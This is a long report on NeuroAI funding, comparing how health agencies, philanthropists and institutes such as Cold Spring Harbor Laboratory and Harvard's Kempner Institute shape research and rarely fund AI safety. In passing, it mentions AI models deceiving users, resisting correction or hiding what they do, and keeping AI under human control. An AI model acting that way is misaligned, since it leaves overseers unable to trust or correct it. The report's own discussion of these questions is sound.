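# Institutes, Funding Programs and Conferences for NeuroAI Research

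## What NeuroAI is and how to tell what a funder favors

NeuroAI is research that uses findings about brains to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and uses AI systems to study brains. Government agencies, universities, private foundations and companies fund it, often with different goals. These goals influence which projects get money and whether anyone asks if the resulting AI is safe.

The usual example of a brain finding that became an AI method comes from vision. In the early 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, works in stages. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used that arrangement to build convolutional networks, image-recognition programs whose early layers detect simple features such as edges and whose later layers combine them. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) trace this history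 in *NeuroAI and Beyond* and give a similar account of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model weigh some words more heavily than others. Their account of attention looks weaker to an outsider, since the AI paper they cite for it was about machine translation.

Maggie Henderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, works in the opposite direction, using AI to study the brain. Henderson's team scans people with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for brain activity, and builds models that predict how each area of the visual cortex will respond to an image. This was hard for years because nobody knew which features of an image (color, texture, shape) drove the responses. Then engineers built deep neural networks that recognize objects, and the activity inside those networks helped predict the activity in people's brains, according to Carnegie Mellon's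 *CMU Builds on Its Strengths To Advance NeuroAI*.

NeuroAI is loosely defined. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Neuroscience + Artificial Intelligence = NeuroAI*, Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, counts AI methods for analyzing brain data among the field's benefits. The Carnegie Mellon article, however, stresses that NeuroAI is more than AI as a laboratory tool. Zador and colleagues describe a two-way program in their introduction, but their abstract defines NeuroAI as "neuroscience-informed artificial intelligence", which covers only the direction from neuroscience to AI. The narrower definition may reflect Anthony Zador's earlier work leading the 2023 white paper that called for NeuroAI as a route to better AI. Because the term is used in both ways, a funder can announce a NeuroAI program without specifying which direction it will fund.

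A health agency funds NeuroAI mainly to understand brains. The BRAIN Initiative, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) program that develops tools for brain research, held a two-day NeuroAI workshop with nearly 2,000 attendees and a panel on defining the term. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* gives the agency's reasons, which are that NeuroAI should help explain the brain as a biological computer and that working out the brain's "source code" matters for brain health. It also mentions better computers, mostly because a brain uses only about as much power as a dim light bulb, while current AI uses more. A philanthropist who wants new algorithms has the opposite priorities. If a theory of memory turned out to be wrong about the hippocampus but made a robot learn faster, the philanthropist would consider it a success, but the health agency would consider the theory refuted.

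Some projects satisfy both kinds of funder. MICrONS, a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections, received money from both the BRAIN Initiative and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. But the direction a funder cares about probably affects which dangers its staff think of first. People who run a health program think of patients, while people who fund more capable AI have more reason to think about what the AI might do, though they may not act on it.

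### Who chooses the research

Funders support NeuroAI in five main ways, and the person who picks the research differs in each.

| Form of support | Who sets the subject | Who picks the projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endowed gift | The donor, in the gift agreement | The institute's directors and faculty, year after year |
| Competitive grant call | Agency or foundation staff, who write the call | Outside reviewers rank proposals and staff make the awards |
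| Fellowship | The funder, usually in broad terms | A committee picks people, who settle on a project with a supervisor |
| Agenda-setting workshop | The organizers and the officials who invite them | Nobody directly; the product is a list of priorities |
| In-house laboratory | The funder | The laboratory's leaders, who hire the scientists |

With an endowment, the university invests the gift and spends the income, so the donor has most of their influence at the start. An agency that issues calls for proposals can change its priorities with every round. One form of funding can also pay for another. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for research outside medicine, supports an institute at Columbia called ARNI (the AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence), which pays for postdoctoral fellows. NSF chose the institute but not what each fellow works on.

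A funder's workshop gives some evidence of what the funder favors, but it doesn't commit the funder to anything. *NeuroAI and Beyond* grew out of an NSF workshop in August 2025 that gathered about seventy researchers and program managers. Its recommendations include fellowships that would place AI-trained scientists in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years, and grants to teams of several laboratories instead of single investigators. Zador and colleagues argue that AI companies have strong incentives to refine the current kind of system, so somebody else has to pay for the alternatives. They may well be right, but they would be eligible for the money, and NSF has not promised to follow their recommendations. The BRAIN Initiative says only that its own workshop's discussions "may inform" later priorities.

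The front matter of the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) shows who sponsored and planned the workshop. The sponsors include drug companies such as Takeda and Sanofi, many NIH institutes, NSF, and foundations including Gatsby and the Simons Foundation's autism program. The planning committee had members from Google DeepMind, Janssen, NSF and several universities. The National Academies warn that statements in the proceedings are those of individual speakers and don't reflect a consensus, so a speaker's call for AI safety research doesn't mean that any sponsor has agreed to fund it.

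### Three things that go by the name of safety

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and keeping them correctable, including under conditions their makers did not foresee. A small part of NeuroAI research addresses it. For example, Aran Nayebi's NeuroAgents Lab at Carnegie Mellon studies how animals explore and adapt without constant instruction, and builds AI agents that do the same. The lab also works on how to keep AI under human control as it becomes more autonomous.

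People who write about NeuroAI and safety far more often have a robot or a medical device in mind. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the original report of the NSF workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues ask how to design robots that are certifiably safe, meaning that they decide correctly and their movements do no physical damage. They propose an approach from control theory in which controllers with mathematical guarantees handle the low levels, near the joints and reflexes, and flexible learned networks handle the levels above. The later paper by Zador and colleagues has a paragraph headed "Ethics and safety" whose main examples are robotic assistants, prosthetic limbs and brain-computer interfaces.

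This kind of safety partly overlaps with technical AI safety. Zador and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning after its release is hard to certify, because it changes after the regulator approves it. This is as much a problem for chatbots as for robot arms. Fellous and colleagues also ask how knowledge of human cognitive biases could improve AI alignment, although they give only the modest example of content moderation that overcorrects and produces absurd results.

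Neuroethics is another separate field, which the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *What is Neuroethics* defines as the study of the ethical, legal and societal implications of neuroscience. Since 2015, the initiative has had a neuroethics working group that advises funded researchers and can suggest questions for future grant calls. Typical topics are what researchers owe to people with brain implants after a trial ends, and how to share brain scans without identifying the people scanned.

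Neuroethics is easy to mistake for AI safety because the two fields share vocabulary. The neuroethics principles of the NIH BRAIN Initiative begin with "Making assessing safety paramount" and go on to autonomy and agency. The principles concern a patient, whose autonomy a device might weaken by altering the activity of a brain circuit, but an AI safety researcher could take them to mean a machine acting on its own.

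### Two meanings of alignment

In AI safety, alignment means giving AI systems the goals and values that their makers or users intend. In NeuroAI papers, the word usually means representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The systems could be two people, a monkey and a human, or, most often in NeuroAI, a model and a brain. One common method is to show both systems the same pictures or sentences, tabulate for each system how differently it responds to the two items in each pair, and correlate the two tables.

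An experiment by Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, shows how far apart the two meanings are. They set out to make "brain-misaligned" language models. They started from small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama and used text that volunteers had read in an fMRI scanner, either a chapter of Harry Potter or stories from a radio show. The training had two goals at once: keep predicting words well, and remove from the model's internal activity whatever would allow someone to predict the reader's scan from it. The score for each small volume of brain was a plain correlation,

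alignment = corr(ŷ, y),

where y is the activity that the scanner recorded for text outside the training set and ŷ is the activity that a linear readout of the model predicts. For comparison they trained twin models on scans in shuffled order, so that the scans no longer matched the text.

Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. The brain-misaligned models did worse than their twins overall, most clearly on grammar and meaning. The result was solid for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it just missed significance on the Harry Potter data and was inconsistent on the radio stories. Merlin and Toneva measured language skill and did not test whether the models deceived users or resisted correction, which a safety researcher would want to know about a misaligned model. How closely a model matches brain scans does not establish whether it will pursue the goals its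 makers intended.

Both meanings can appear in one paper. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) compare models with brain scans of 170 people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. They define brain alignment as similarity of activity. A few pages later, they describe one of their models as trained to "align with human creative preferences", which is much closer to the safety researcher's sense.

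Some researchers think brain-like models may also be safer, and Merlin and Toneva mention this idea as a motive for the field. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat value alignment as a separate goal and suggest that human-like representations could at least be a step toward it. Some direct evidence comes from *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), which reports that agents with more human-like representations learned human values faster and more safely. But the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues also cites a U-shaped result, in which models very similar to humans and models very unlike them both generalized from less data than the models in between. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that standard brain-similarity benchmarks poorly distinguish models with similar scores, even where a finer comparison shows that the models differ. A grant for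 brain-aligned models is therefore NeuroAI funding, and it counts as safety funding only if the researchers also test how the models behave.

### Where a safety aim would show

The easiest evidence to find is a funder's stated aims, in mission statements, press releases and opening speeches. These show what the funder wants people to associate with its money, but a funder can mention safety without spending anything on it. A university or institute whose mission leaves safety out may still house a laboratory that works on it, like Nayebi's.

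The text of a grant call is stronger evidence, since applicants write their proposals to fit it and reviewers score against it. If a call includes work on keeping AI systems correctable, someone will propose it. But a call doesn't show what the winners went on to do, and leaving safety out of a call does not rule it out. This evidence is often missing for endowed institutes and in-house laboratories, which may issue no public research calls.

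Budget lines and salaried posts are the best sign of intent, because money a funder sets aside for safety can't be spent on something else. Private funders seldom publish such detailed budgets. When they do, a line's label needs checking against the three meanings above, because "safety" in an implant trial's budget refers to monitoring patients. An advertised post may also never be filled.

Published results show what researchers did, but they arrive years after the award, and many papers credit several funders, so it can be hard to tell which funder paid for which work. *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, offers a useful rule. A paper counts as safety research only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper is not enough. ETO also excludes work that only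 makes AI more accurate or efficient, which would rule out most research on low-power brain-like chips. Its broad definition does include research on how systems handle unfamiliar data, so a fair amount of NeuroAI work on robustness could qualify, whether or not the funder had safety in mind.

### How much AI research concerns safety

Whether a funder's interest in safety is low depends on what is normal. The most recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post covering all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes, which separated safety from general reliability and fairness. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 and 8.3% (999 of 11,979) in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026. Interpretability,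 the study of what a trained model represents and how it reaches its outputs, was the largest topic over the whole period.

Older counts give different numbers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023, or some 45,000 safety articles, using a broad definition and a classifier that ETO admits makes mistakes. The share is low despite the broad definition because ETO divides by the whole English-language AI literature and its data stop just before the steepest growth at the conferences. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%, but covered only leading companies and universities.

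The 8.3% figure is the best current benchmark for a funder whose researchers publish at machine learning conferences. For a funder whose grantees published fifty papers there in 2026, about four safety papers would be average. The figure counts papers, not dollars, and it misses preprints and workshop papers, where much safety work appears. To trace funding, the LessWrong study searched for a fixed list of safety organizations and funders, and linked only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers to any of them. It would miss a NeuroAI foundation not on the list, so its numbers for funders are lower bounds. For a health agency whose grantees publish mainly in neuroscience journals, 8.3% is almost certainly too high a benchmark.

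## Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's NeuroAI program

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory is a nonprofit biomedical research institute on Long Island, New York. In late 2021 it began recruiting AI researchers to work in laboratories that study the brain, with no neuroscience training required. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador led the effort with his colleagues Alexei Koulakov and Tatiana Engel.

Zador trained in both fields as a graduate student at Yale and joined the laboratory in 1999. His group studies how rodents make decisions about sounds, and maps the brain's wiring by tagging neurons with genetic barcodes. According to the Zador Lab website, he founded Cosyne, a computational neuroscience meeting that now draws more than 900 participants, and co-founded the NAISys meeting on neuroscience and AI. He later sat on the scientific planning committee for the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI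 Workshop 2024* (2024).

### Scholars and interns

In its recruitment notice *NeuroAI Scholars* (2022), Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory sought people with a PhD in AI or machine learning, though it would consider exceptional candidates without one. Each scholar would join a neuroscience laboratory, with a faculty mentor, and set up an independent research program there. Appointments usually lasted two years, with a chance of moving to a tenure-track post. The laboratory promised pay well above the usual postdoctoral level, probably because the same people could work for AI companies, but gave no figure. The Chen Institute's *From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems (NAISys)* describes the April 2022 meeting as the program's kickoff.

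According to the notice, the program's primary goal was to draw on brain research to develop new kinds of AI algorithms, and using AI to study the brain was secondary. The notice included a link to a different postdoctoral program for applicants who mainly wanted to use AI on biological data. The laboratory, a biology institute, was therefore funding research meant mainly to improve AI, which is closer to the philanthropist's priorities than to the health agency's.

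The scholars did not keep strictly to this. One of them, Daruwalla, lists three lines of research on his website, and the first is applying machine learning to neuroscience data. One project uses 3D pose estimation to track the facial expressions of mice. Such work seems hard to avoid when an AI specialist spends years among experimenters with data to analyze, and it may be part of how the specialist learns neuroscience.

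Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt, funded the program. Luis Sandoval, a communications specialist at the laboratory, named the funder when announcing the program but not the amount, which does not appear to be public. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *2023 CSHL Annual Report Executive Summary* (2024) lists the Schmidts and Schmidt Futures in a band of donors above $30,000, without saying what the gift was for. That threshold is too low to indicate the size of the gift, since $30,000 would not pay one scholar for a year.

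The laboratory later added summer internships for AI graduate students. Its notice for summer 2023, *NeuroAI Summer Research Intern*, offered $6,500 a month to work in a neuroscience laboratory and again required no neuroscience training. The notice for summer 2026, *NeuroAI Research Intern*, offered the same stipend and stated the same primary goal. That internship was open to master's and PhD students, with preference given to PhD students, and the laboratory planned to start reviewing applications on December 15, 2025.

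It is less clear whether the Scholars program is still running. The original notice closed in July 2023, and there is no sign of a public call for new scholars in 2026. In late 2025 the Zador Lab website still listed two scholars, Kyle Daruwalla and Christian Pehle, though Daruwalla was by then advertising his search for a faculty job. Most likely, the program was continuing for its existing scholars but had stopped taking new ones, though the laboratory has not announced its end.

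The laboratory has also kept investing in the field in other ways. It hired David Klindt, a machine learning researcher who had worked at Stanford and Meta, as an assistant professor. Samuel Diamond, in *David Klindt joins CSHL neuroAI team*, described the NeuroAI program as "poised for major expansion" under a building project. In December 2025, the laboratory launched a new doctoral track, which its *School of Biological Sciences launches BioAI Ph.D. program* places at the interface of biology and AI. The Cowley group, recruiting for the track in *bioAI PhD student position at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, NY USA*, wanted students with quantitative degrees to build computational methods for biological experiments. This is mostly the direction that the Scholars notice had ruled out.

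### What the white paper asked funders to buy

The Scholars program was a small version of what Zador wanted governments to do on a large scale. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) set out the case. Its 27 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two founders of modern deep learning, and many prominent neuroscientists.

They proposed the "embodied Turing test" as the goal. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes the test if its behavior is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

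Zador and colleagues based their argument for starting with animals on evolution. Abstract thought is a recent addition to much older abilities to perceive and move, so they expected that matching animals would be most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. If they were right, neuroscience has a large advantage, because neuroscientists mostly study animals such as flies, fish and rodents. If AI can reach human-level reasoning by some other route, the test is still good for robotics but offers little guidance for AI in general. Zador and colleagues did not really address this possibility in the white paper, beyond observing that a growing number of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

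They asked for money for three purposes, without putting a price on any of them:

- **Training.** They wanted researchers equally at home in engineering and neuroscience. Governments had funded neuroscience training mainly to improve health and understand the brain, and the authors suggest this may be why decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's work on vision and the widespread use of convolutional networks.
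- **A shared computing platform.** Training one network to control one simulated body could take days on specialized hardware, and the test would require many groups to train many agents repeatedly. They compared the platform to a particle accelerator or a large telescope.
- **Basic research on neural computation.** Here the goal was to move from cataloging the brain's cells and simple circuits to explaining how the whole system produces intelligent behavior.

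Zador and colleagues also wanted the US government to support a centralized effort, under either existing agencies or a new one. They objected that the National Science Foundation's AI institutes funded AI inspired by neuroscience in the usual academic way, with separate groups pursuing separate questions.

Of the white paper's requests, the one for basic research is the easiest to call met, but the paper acknowledges that funders such as the BRAIN Initiative were already paying for it. *Trainees' perspectives and recommendations for catalyzing the next generation of NeuroAI researchers* (Luppi, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on training, from a survey of about a hundred students, postdocs and junior industry researchers. It notes that several new NeuroAI institutes had opened, but 51% of respondents had no dedicated NeuroAI funding, and 25% named lack of money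 as the main barrier to their work. About a third had no formal training in AI, compared with 17% who had none in neuroscience.

The same survey suggests that few people want what the Scholars program offered. Luppi and colleagues sorted the respondents into three groups by their answers. The smallest group, with 24 people, was the only one in which more people preferred using neuroscience to improve AI than preferred using AI to study neuroscience. Its members were also more likely to have NeuroAI funding. The survey targeted people who call themselves NeuroAI trainees, so it provides little evidence about AI graduates who have never considered the field, the people Cold Spring Harbor was trying to reach.

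The goal of a shared platform looks furthest from being met. In the 2026 roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues were still asking for access to hardware, along with community standards and ethics. Roadmaps usually include requests for more resources, but the group would have had less reason to ask for hardware if the field already had its equivalent of a particle accelerator.

### What the researchers produced

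The best-known result concerns how genomes encode innate behavior. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, far too few to specify every connection in the human cortex, which would take roughly 10¹⁵. Yet spiders spin webs and monkeys fear snakes with little or no practice, so the genome must contain compact rules that wire a brain well enough to produce working behavior.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built an artificial version with two neural networks. The large one does a task, such as recognizing images. The small one plays the role of the genome: given binary labels for any two neurons in the large network, it outputs the strength of the connection between them. The aim is to find a small network G that minimizes

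J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀(G) is the large network's error rate before it has had any training of its own, H(G) is the complexity of the small network (in practice, its number of parameters), and γ sets how much complexity counts against performance.

The researchers train the large network on the task for a few steps, then train the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, which it can only do approximately because it is much smaller. They load the approximate strengths back into the large network and repeat the process. After many rounds, they test the large network with exactly the strengths the small one produces, without further training.

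On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network had about 600,000 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A small network with about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression, produced a large network that immediately scored 94%. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the connections, so the small network had learned more than the general spread of connection strengths. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

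Shuvaev and colleagues had also hoped that compressing a network this way would keep only its most general features, which would help with new tasks. The evidence was mixed. A network compressed on digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. Early layers compressed on CIFAR-10 did help with photographs of house numbers, though the compressed networks started ahead and learned no faster afterward.

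Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's news story *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* described the untrained algorithm as almost as effective as state-of-the-art AI at tasks like image recognition. That is too generous, since the benchmarks are small and old, and 76% is well short of 89%. Koulakov was more careful in the same story, saying that the brain's compression is about 400,000-fold and that current technology cannot match it. Schmidt Futures was one of three funders, but the authors were not NeuroAI Scholars, and a first preprint dates from March 2021, before the program began recruiting.

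The scholars have worked on forgetting. A neural network that learns a second task often loses the first, a problem animals mostly avoid. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla, 2024) starts with a system that predicts by a weighted vote among many fixed experts, where each expert's weight is its probability given the data so far. Each new piece of data multiplies the weights, and the order of multiplication does not matter, so the system cannot forget an old task by learning a new one.

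They then show that an ordinary network is approximately such a vote, with one expert for each parameter:

p(y|x, W) ≈ Σᵢ (|Δwᵢ| / z) · p(y|x, fᵢ).

Here p(y|x, W) is the probability a network with parameters W assigns to label y for input x, Δwᵢ is the distance of parameter i from a nearby reference point, z is the total of those distances, and fᵢ is the expert that parameter i contributes. Updating the weights by the rules of probability is almost the same as stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, applied to one example at a time. This would explain the earlier observation that its plainest version forgets less than the usual version, which adds momentum from previous steps.

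The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely wide networks, where the experts stay fixed. In real networks the experts change during training, and Benjamin and colleagues found that the strict form of their rule stopped working as this happened. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight. The theory is elegant, but neuroscience only motivates it, and the derivation uses probability and calculus rather than brain measurements.

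### Ethics without AI safety

None of the recruitment notices mentions AI safety, alignment or ethics, though scholars could set their own research programs and so could have chosen to work on safety. No detailed budget is public, so we can't tell whether any money was set aside for it. The two papers described above are about compression and forgetting, so neither counts as safety research under the Emerging Technology Observatory's rule that safety must be a paper's main subject.

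In the white paper, Zador and colleagues wanted training programs to give researchers "the ethical tools needed to ensure that the development of AI benefits society", and they listed ethics among the things government investment should cover. The phrase about ethical tools was added after the preprint, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022). The preprint predicted artificial agents whose abilities would "match and perhaps even surpass those of humans", while the published version says only that they will match them. Neither version discusses how people would keep such agents under control.

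The white paper comes closest to technical AI safety in its discussion of brittleness. A self-driving car that has never seen a crate fall off a truck may not recognize the danger, and it may treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle it must avoid. Zador and colleagues present this brittleness as a barrier to wider use of AI, and they propose making AI more capable in the way animals are.

In September 2024 the laboratory published a piece called *NeuroAI with an eye on equity*. The summary on its faculty page, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Anthony Zador*, is that researchers there want to build AI that benefits everyone, "not just the lucky few." This is ethics in the sense of who gets the benefits. It concerns neither the control of AI systems nor neuroethics. It does fit the laboratory's research on efficiency. A few months earlier Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had promoted a learning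 rule by Daruwalla, in which each artificial neuron adjusts as it goes instead of waiting for the whole network to update, as a way to make AI use less energy and so become more accessible. (The Air Force Research Laboratory and the National Science Foundation paid for that one.)

Some of the white paper's authors later wrote about AI safety directly. Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long research agenda (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024). Neither Zador nor anyone else from Cold Spring Harbor was a co-author.

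## Harvard's Kempner Institute

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a Harvard research institute that applies neuroscience to AI and AI to neuroscience. In December 2021, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced $500 million for it through their philanthropic company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI). Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute* puts this at $33 million a year for 15 years. The annual amount was more than a tenth of the roughly $300 million in nonfederal research support that Harvard then received each year.

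The gift pays for ten new faculty posts, computing equipment, and support for everyone from undergraduates to postdoctoral fellows. CZI's premise was that the next generation of AI needs the principles brains use for fast, flexible reasoning, and that explaining brains needs theories developed for AI. The co-directors are Sham Kakade, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of machine learning, and Bernardo Sabatini, a neurobiologist who studies how the connections between neurons change. In Harvard SEAS's *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence*, Sabatini said the institute itself would be "all dry lab, purely computational." It would use data from animal experiments done elsewhere and fund some of them through grants.

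AI safety was not among the announced aims, though some speakers at the September 2022 launch touched on related concerns. Chan said that "we barely know how these systems work" and that helping machines make good choices was even harder, according to Harvard Magazine's *Human and Machine Intelligence*. The co-directors' near-term goals included overcoming hurdles to artificial general intelligence. In the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Science, Tech, and AI Leaders Convene to Launch Kempner Institute*, Zuckerberg hoped that researchers would learn how intelligent systems break and how to repair them, but he immediately applied this to curing disease. Lawrence Bacow, then Harvard's president, mentioned HAL, the computer that goes wrong in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and told the audience "we're not going to go there."

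Kakade had given a fuller answer when the gift was announced, saying that the institute would pursue knowledge within ethical frameworks and connect with scholars and policymakers who work on the pitfalls of AI. This plan leaves most of the work on those pitfalls to people outside the institute.

### The donors and their critics

Chan and Zuckerberg were "reportedly deeply involved" in planning the institute, according to Harvard Magazine. Bacow praised them in The Harvard Crimson for having as much expertise in the subject as the people they would be supporting, "if not more." Donors who believe this about themselves have a reason to want a say in the research.

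There is little sign that the donors have since influenced the institute's research. The steering committee named at the launch consisted of ten Harvard professors, and the institute's research fellows set their own agendas. *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* (John, 2026) quotes Saphra, who left in June 2026, describing "a dizzying level of intellectual freedom in research", though a farewell article on the institute's own website would be unlikely to include complaints. The launch announcements don't cover whether the donors review the work or could stop paying. The 15-year term may also give the donors some influence because, unlike an endowment, the funding will need to be replaced around 2036, and Harvard is likely to ask its present donors first.

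The most relevant criticism came from students who supported the institute. In an editorial, the board of The Harvard Crimson (2022) acknowledged concerns that it seemed "broadly unconcerned" with AI ethics. The editors mentioned racist and sexist behavior by machine learning systems, and that a general AI with the wrong values could be an existential risk. They still thought Harvard should go ahead, because nobody requires every new initiative in other fields to include ethics research. They proposed a separate AI ethics institute, and saw an advantage in the donors' neglect of the subject because they doubted that Zuckerberg was the right person to fund research on right and wrong.

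This argument works better for ethics than for technical AI safety. Philosophers can study fairness elsewhere, but testing whether a large model hides what it is doing requires the model, chips to run it and engineers who know how, and Harvard has put these resources at the Kempner Institute. The Harvard Independent, another student paper, objected to the donor himself and blamed Meta for lost lives and damage to American democracy.

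A more serious allegation came from Joan Donovan, who had led a misinformation project at the Harvard Kennedy School. Montgomery (2023), in *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS*, reported Donovan's claim that the school ended the project to protect donors with ties to Meta. Donovan's disclosure cited the $500 million gift as a possible influence because it came a few months after the school obtained the "Facebook Files," which were leaked internal documents. The school called the claims of donor interference false and said that its rules require a faculty member to lead every research project, but it had not found one despite looking. It also told Fortune (2023) that it had received no part of the gift. The timing is weak evidence by itself, and Donovan's complaint concerned the Kennedy School, not research at the Kempner.

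### The institute in late 2025 and 2026

The Kempner Institute's *Annual Report* (2025), published in December, lists 421 community members, including 74 investigators and other faculty, 20 research fellows and 49 PhD students from 11 graduate programs. Most of the faculty are affiliates who hold their posts elsewhere at Harvard. Research fellowships last up to three years and include a salary and research funds. The institute also supported nearly 50 undergraduate projects. It held its first symposium, Frontiers in NeuroAI, in June 2025.

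The institute sorts its research into three themes:

- **Innovation in AI** covers new kinds of models, including models for medicine. One of these, ATOMICA, learns how molecules such as proteins and lipids fit together, atom by atom.
- **The science of AI** is the attempt to explain why training works, how performance changes with scale, and what goes on inside a trained model. Interpretability belongs here.
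- **AI and the brain** is what the institute itself calls NeuroAI. Researchers compare brains with artificial networks, study how animals learn from reward, and use AI to analyze recordings of neurons and behavior.

Only the third theme has to involve a brain, and the faculty hires also lean toward AI. By the end of 2025, the institute had chosen six Institute Investigators, who seem to hold the posts the gift created. Kanaka Rajan and SueYeon Chung work on the theory of neural circuits. The other four (Kianté Brantley, Yilun Du, Michael Albergo and Qianqian Wang) work mainly on AI.

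Of the profiles in the annual report, Brantley's comes closest to AI safety. It describes his focus as the "misalignment issues" of systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Most of the work it describes, however, aims to make reinforcement learning (training by reward) more efficient and more stable.

Albergo and Wang took up their posts in July 2026, according to the Kempner Institute's timeline. The institute has also started Accelerator Awards, received its first international visiting scholars, and made an agreement with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Nada Amin and Sitan Chen are two new associate faculty members, according to a headline beside Park (2026), in *The ExaFLOP Era*. Saphra went to Boston University, and Alex Damian, who studies the mathematics of deep learning, went to MIT.

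In July 2026 the institute named 16 graduate fellows, bringing the total to 63. *Kempner Institute Announces Recipients of 2026 Graduate Fellowships* (John, 2026) includes a short statement of research aims from each. About half want to study brains, bodies or movement, and most of the rest want to build or train AI, which is a more even split than among the faculty hires. Valerie Costa hopes to make both biological and artificial intelligence more interpretable. None of the 16 mentions safety or alignment, though Hadi Khalaf works on a problem that safety researchers share, designing reliable AI from weak supervision (training signals that are sparse or imperfect).

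### What the computing cluster favors

Of everything the gift funds, computing probably has the most influence on which projects happen. In 2021 Kakade said that research on the algorithms that need the most data was increasingly possible only in the biggest industrial laboratories, and that academics on grants struggle to get enough computing. The institute therefore bought its own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Its cluster opened in February 2023 with 144 GPUs, and The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported the arrival of newer H100 chips that November. Before the latest expansion, the cluster had a little over 500. In its annual report, the institute planned for about 1,100 in 2026, and the counts listed in the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* add up to 1,144.

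Graduate fellowships include access to the cluster, so a student whose idea needs a hundred training runs doesn't have to raise money for them first. This makes such ideas much more attractive to pursue. The annual report describes several results of this kind, which a professor with eight GPUs would have trouble producing. David Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained models on different datasets, including code and ordinary language, and found simple curves that predict a model's error on one dataset from its error on another. Another team measured the critical batch size, roughly the number of examples a model can process at once before adding more stops saving time, and found that it grows with the amount of training data but not with the size of the model. A third group worked out how performance falls when the computer stores numbers with fewer digits.

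The cluster makes it nearly free for neuroscientists to fit a larger model to existing recordings, but it doesn't make recording from another mouse any cheaper. Neuroscientists therefore benefit more from the cluster if they turn their questions into computing problems. Rajan's group used recordings from zebrafish, mice and worms to train POCO, a model that forecasts the activity of individual neurons. The cluster alone doesn't explain the institute's emphasis on machine learning, though, since the directors also chose to hire mostly AI researchers.

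The institute reported more than 750,000 jobs and 3 million GPU hours on its cluster in a year, with utilization consistently above 95%. The average job took about four GPU hours, which means that much of the use was small experiments. The older cluster's 528 GPUs could supply about 4.6 million hours in a full year, so the GPU-hour and utilization figures may cover different periods or count use differently. Demand was high enough for the institute to double the cluster. Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, said in the Kempner Institute's announcement that the expansion would allow research "that would not otherwise be possible."

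The institute describes its computing as unmatched in academic environments anywhere, but the University of Texas makes a similar claim. In UT News' *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025), the university said it would dedicate more than 1,000 advanced GPUs to its Center for Generative AI, and called the result unrivaled in academia. It reserved those GPUs for work that needs hundreds at a time, which favors a few large models. The Kempner's users mostly run many smaller jobs, which suits controlled comparisons and would suit safety experiments equally well if people proposed them.

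### Results from puzzles, vision and practice

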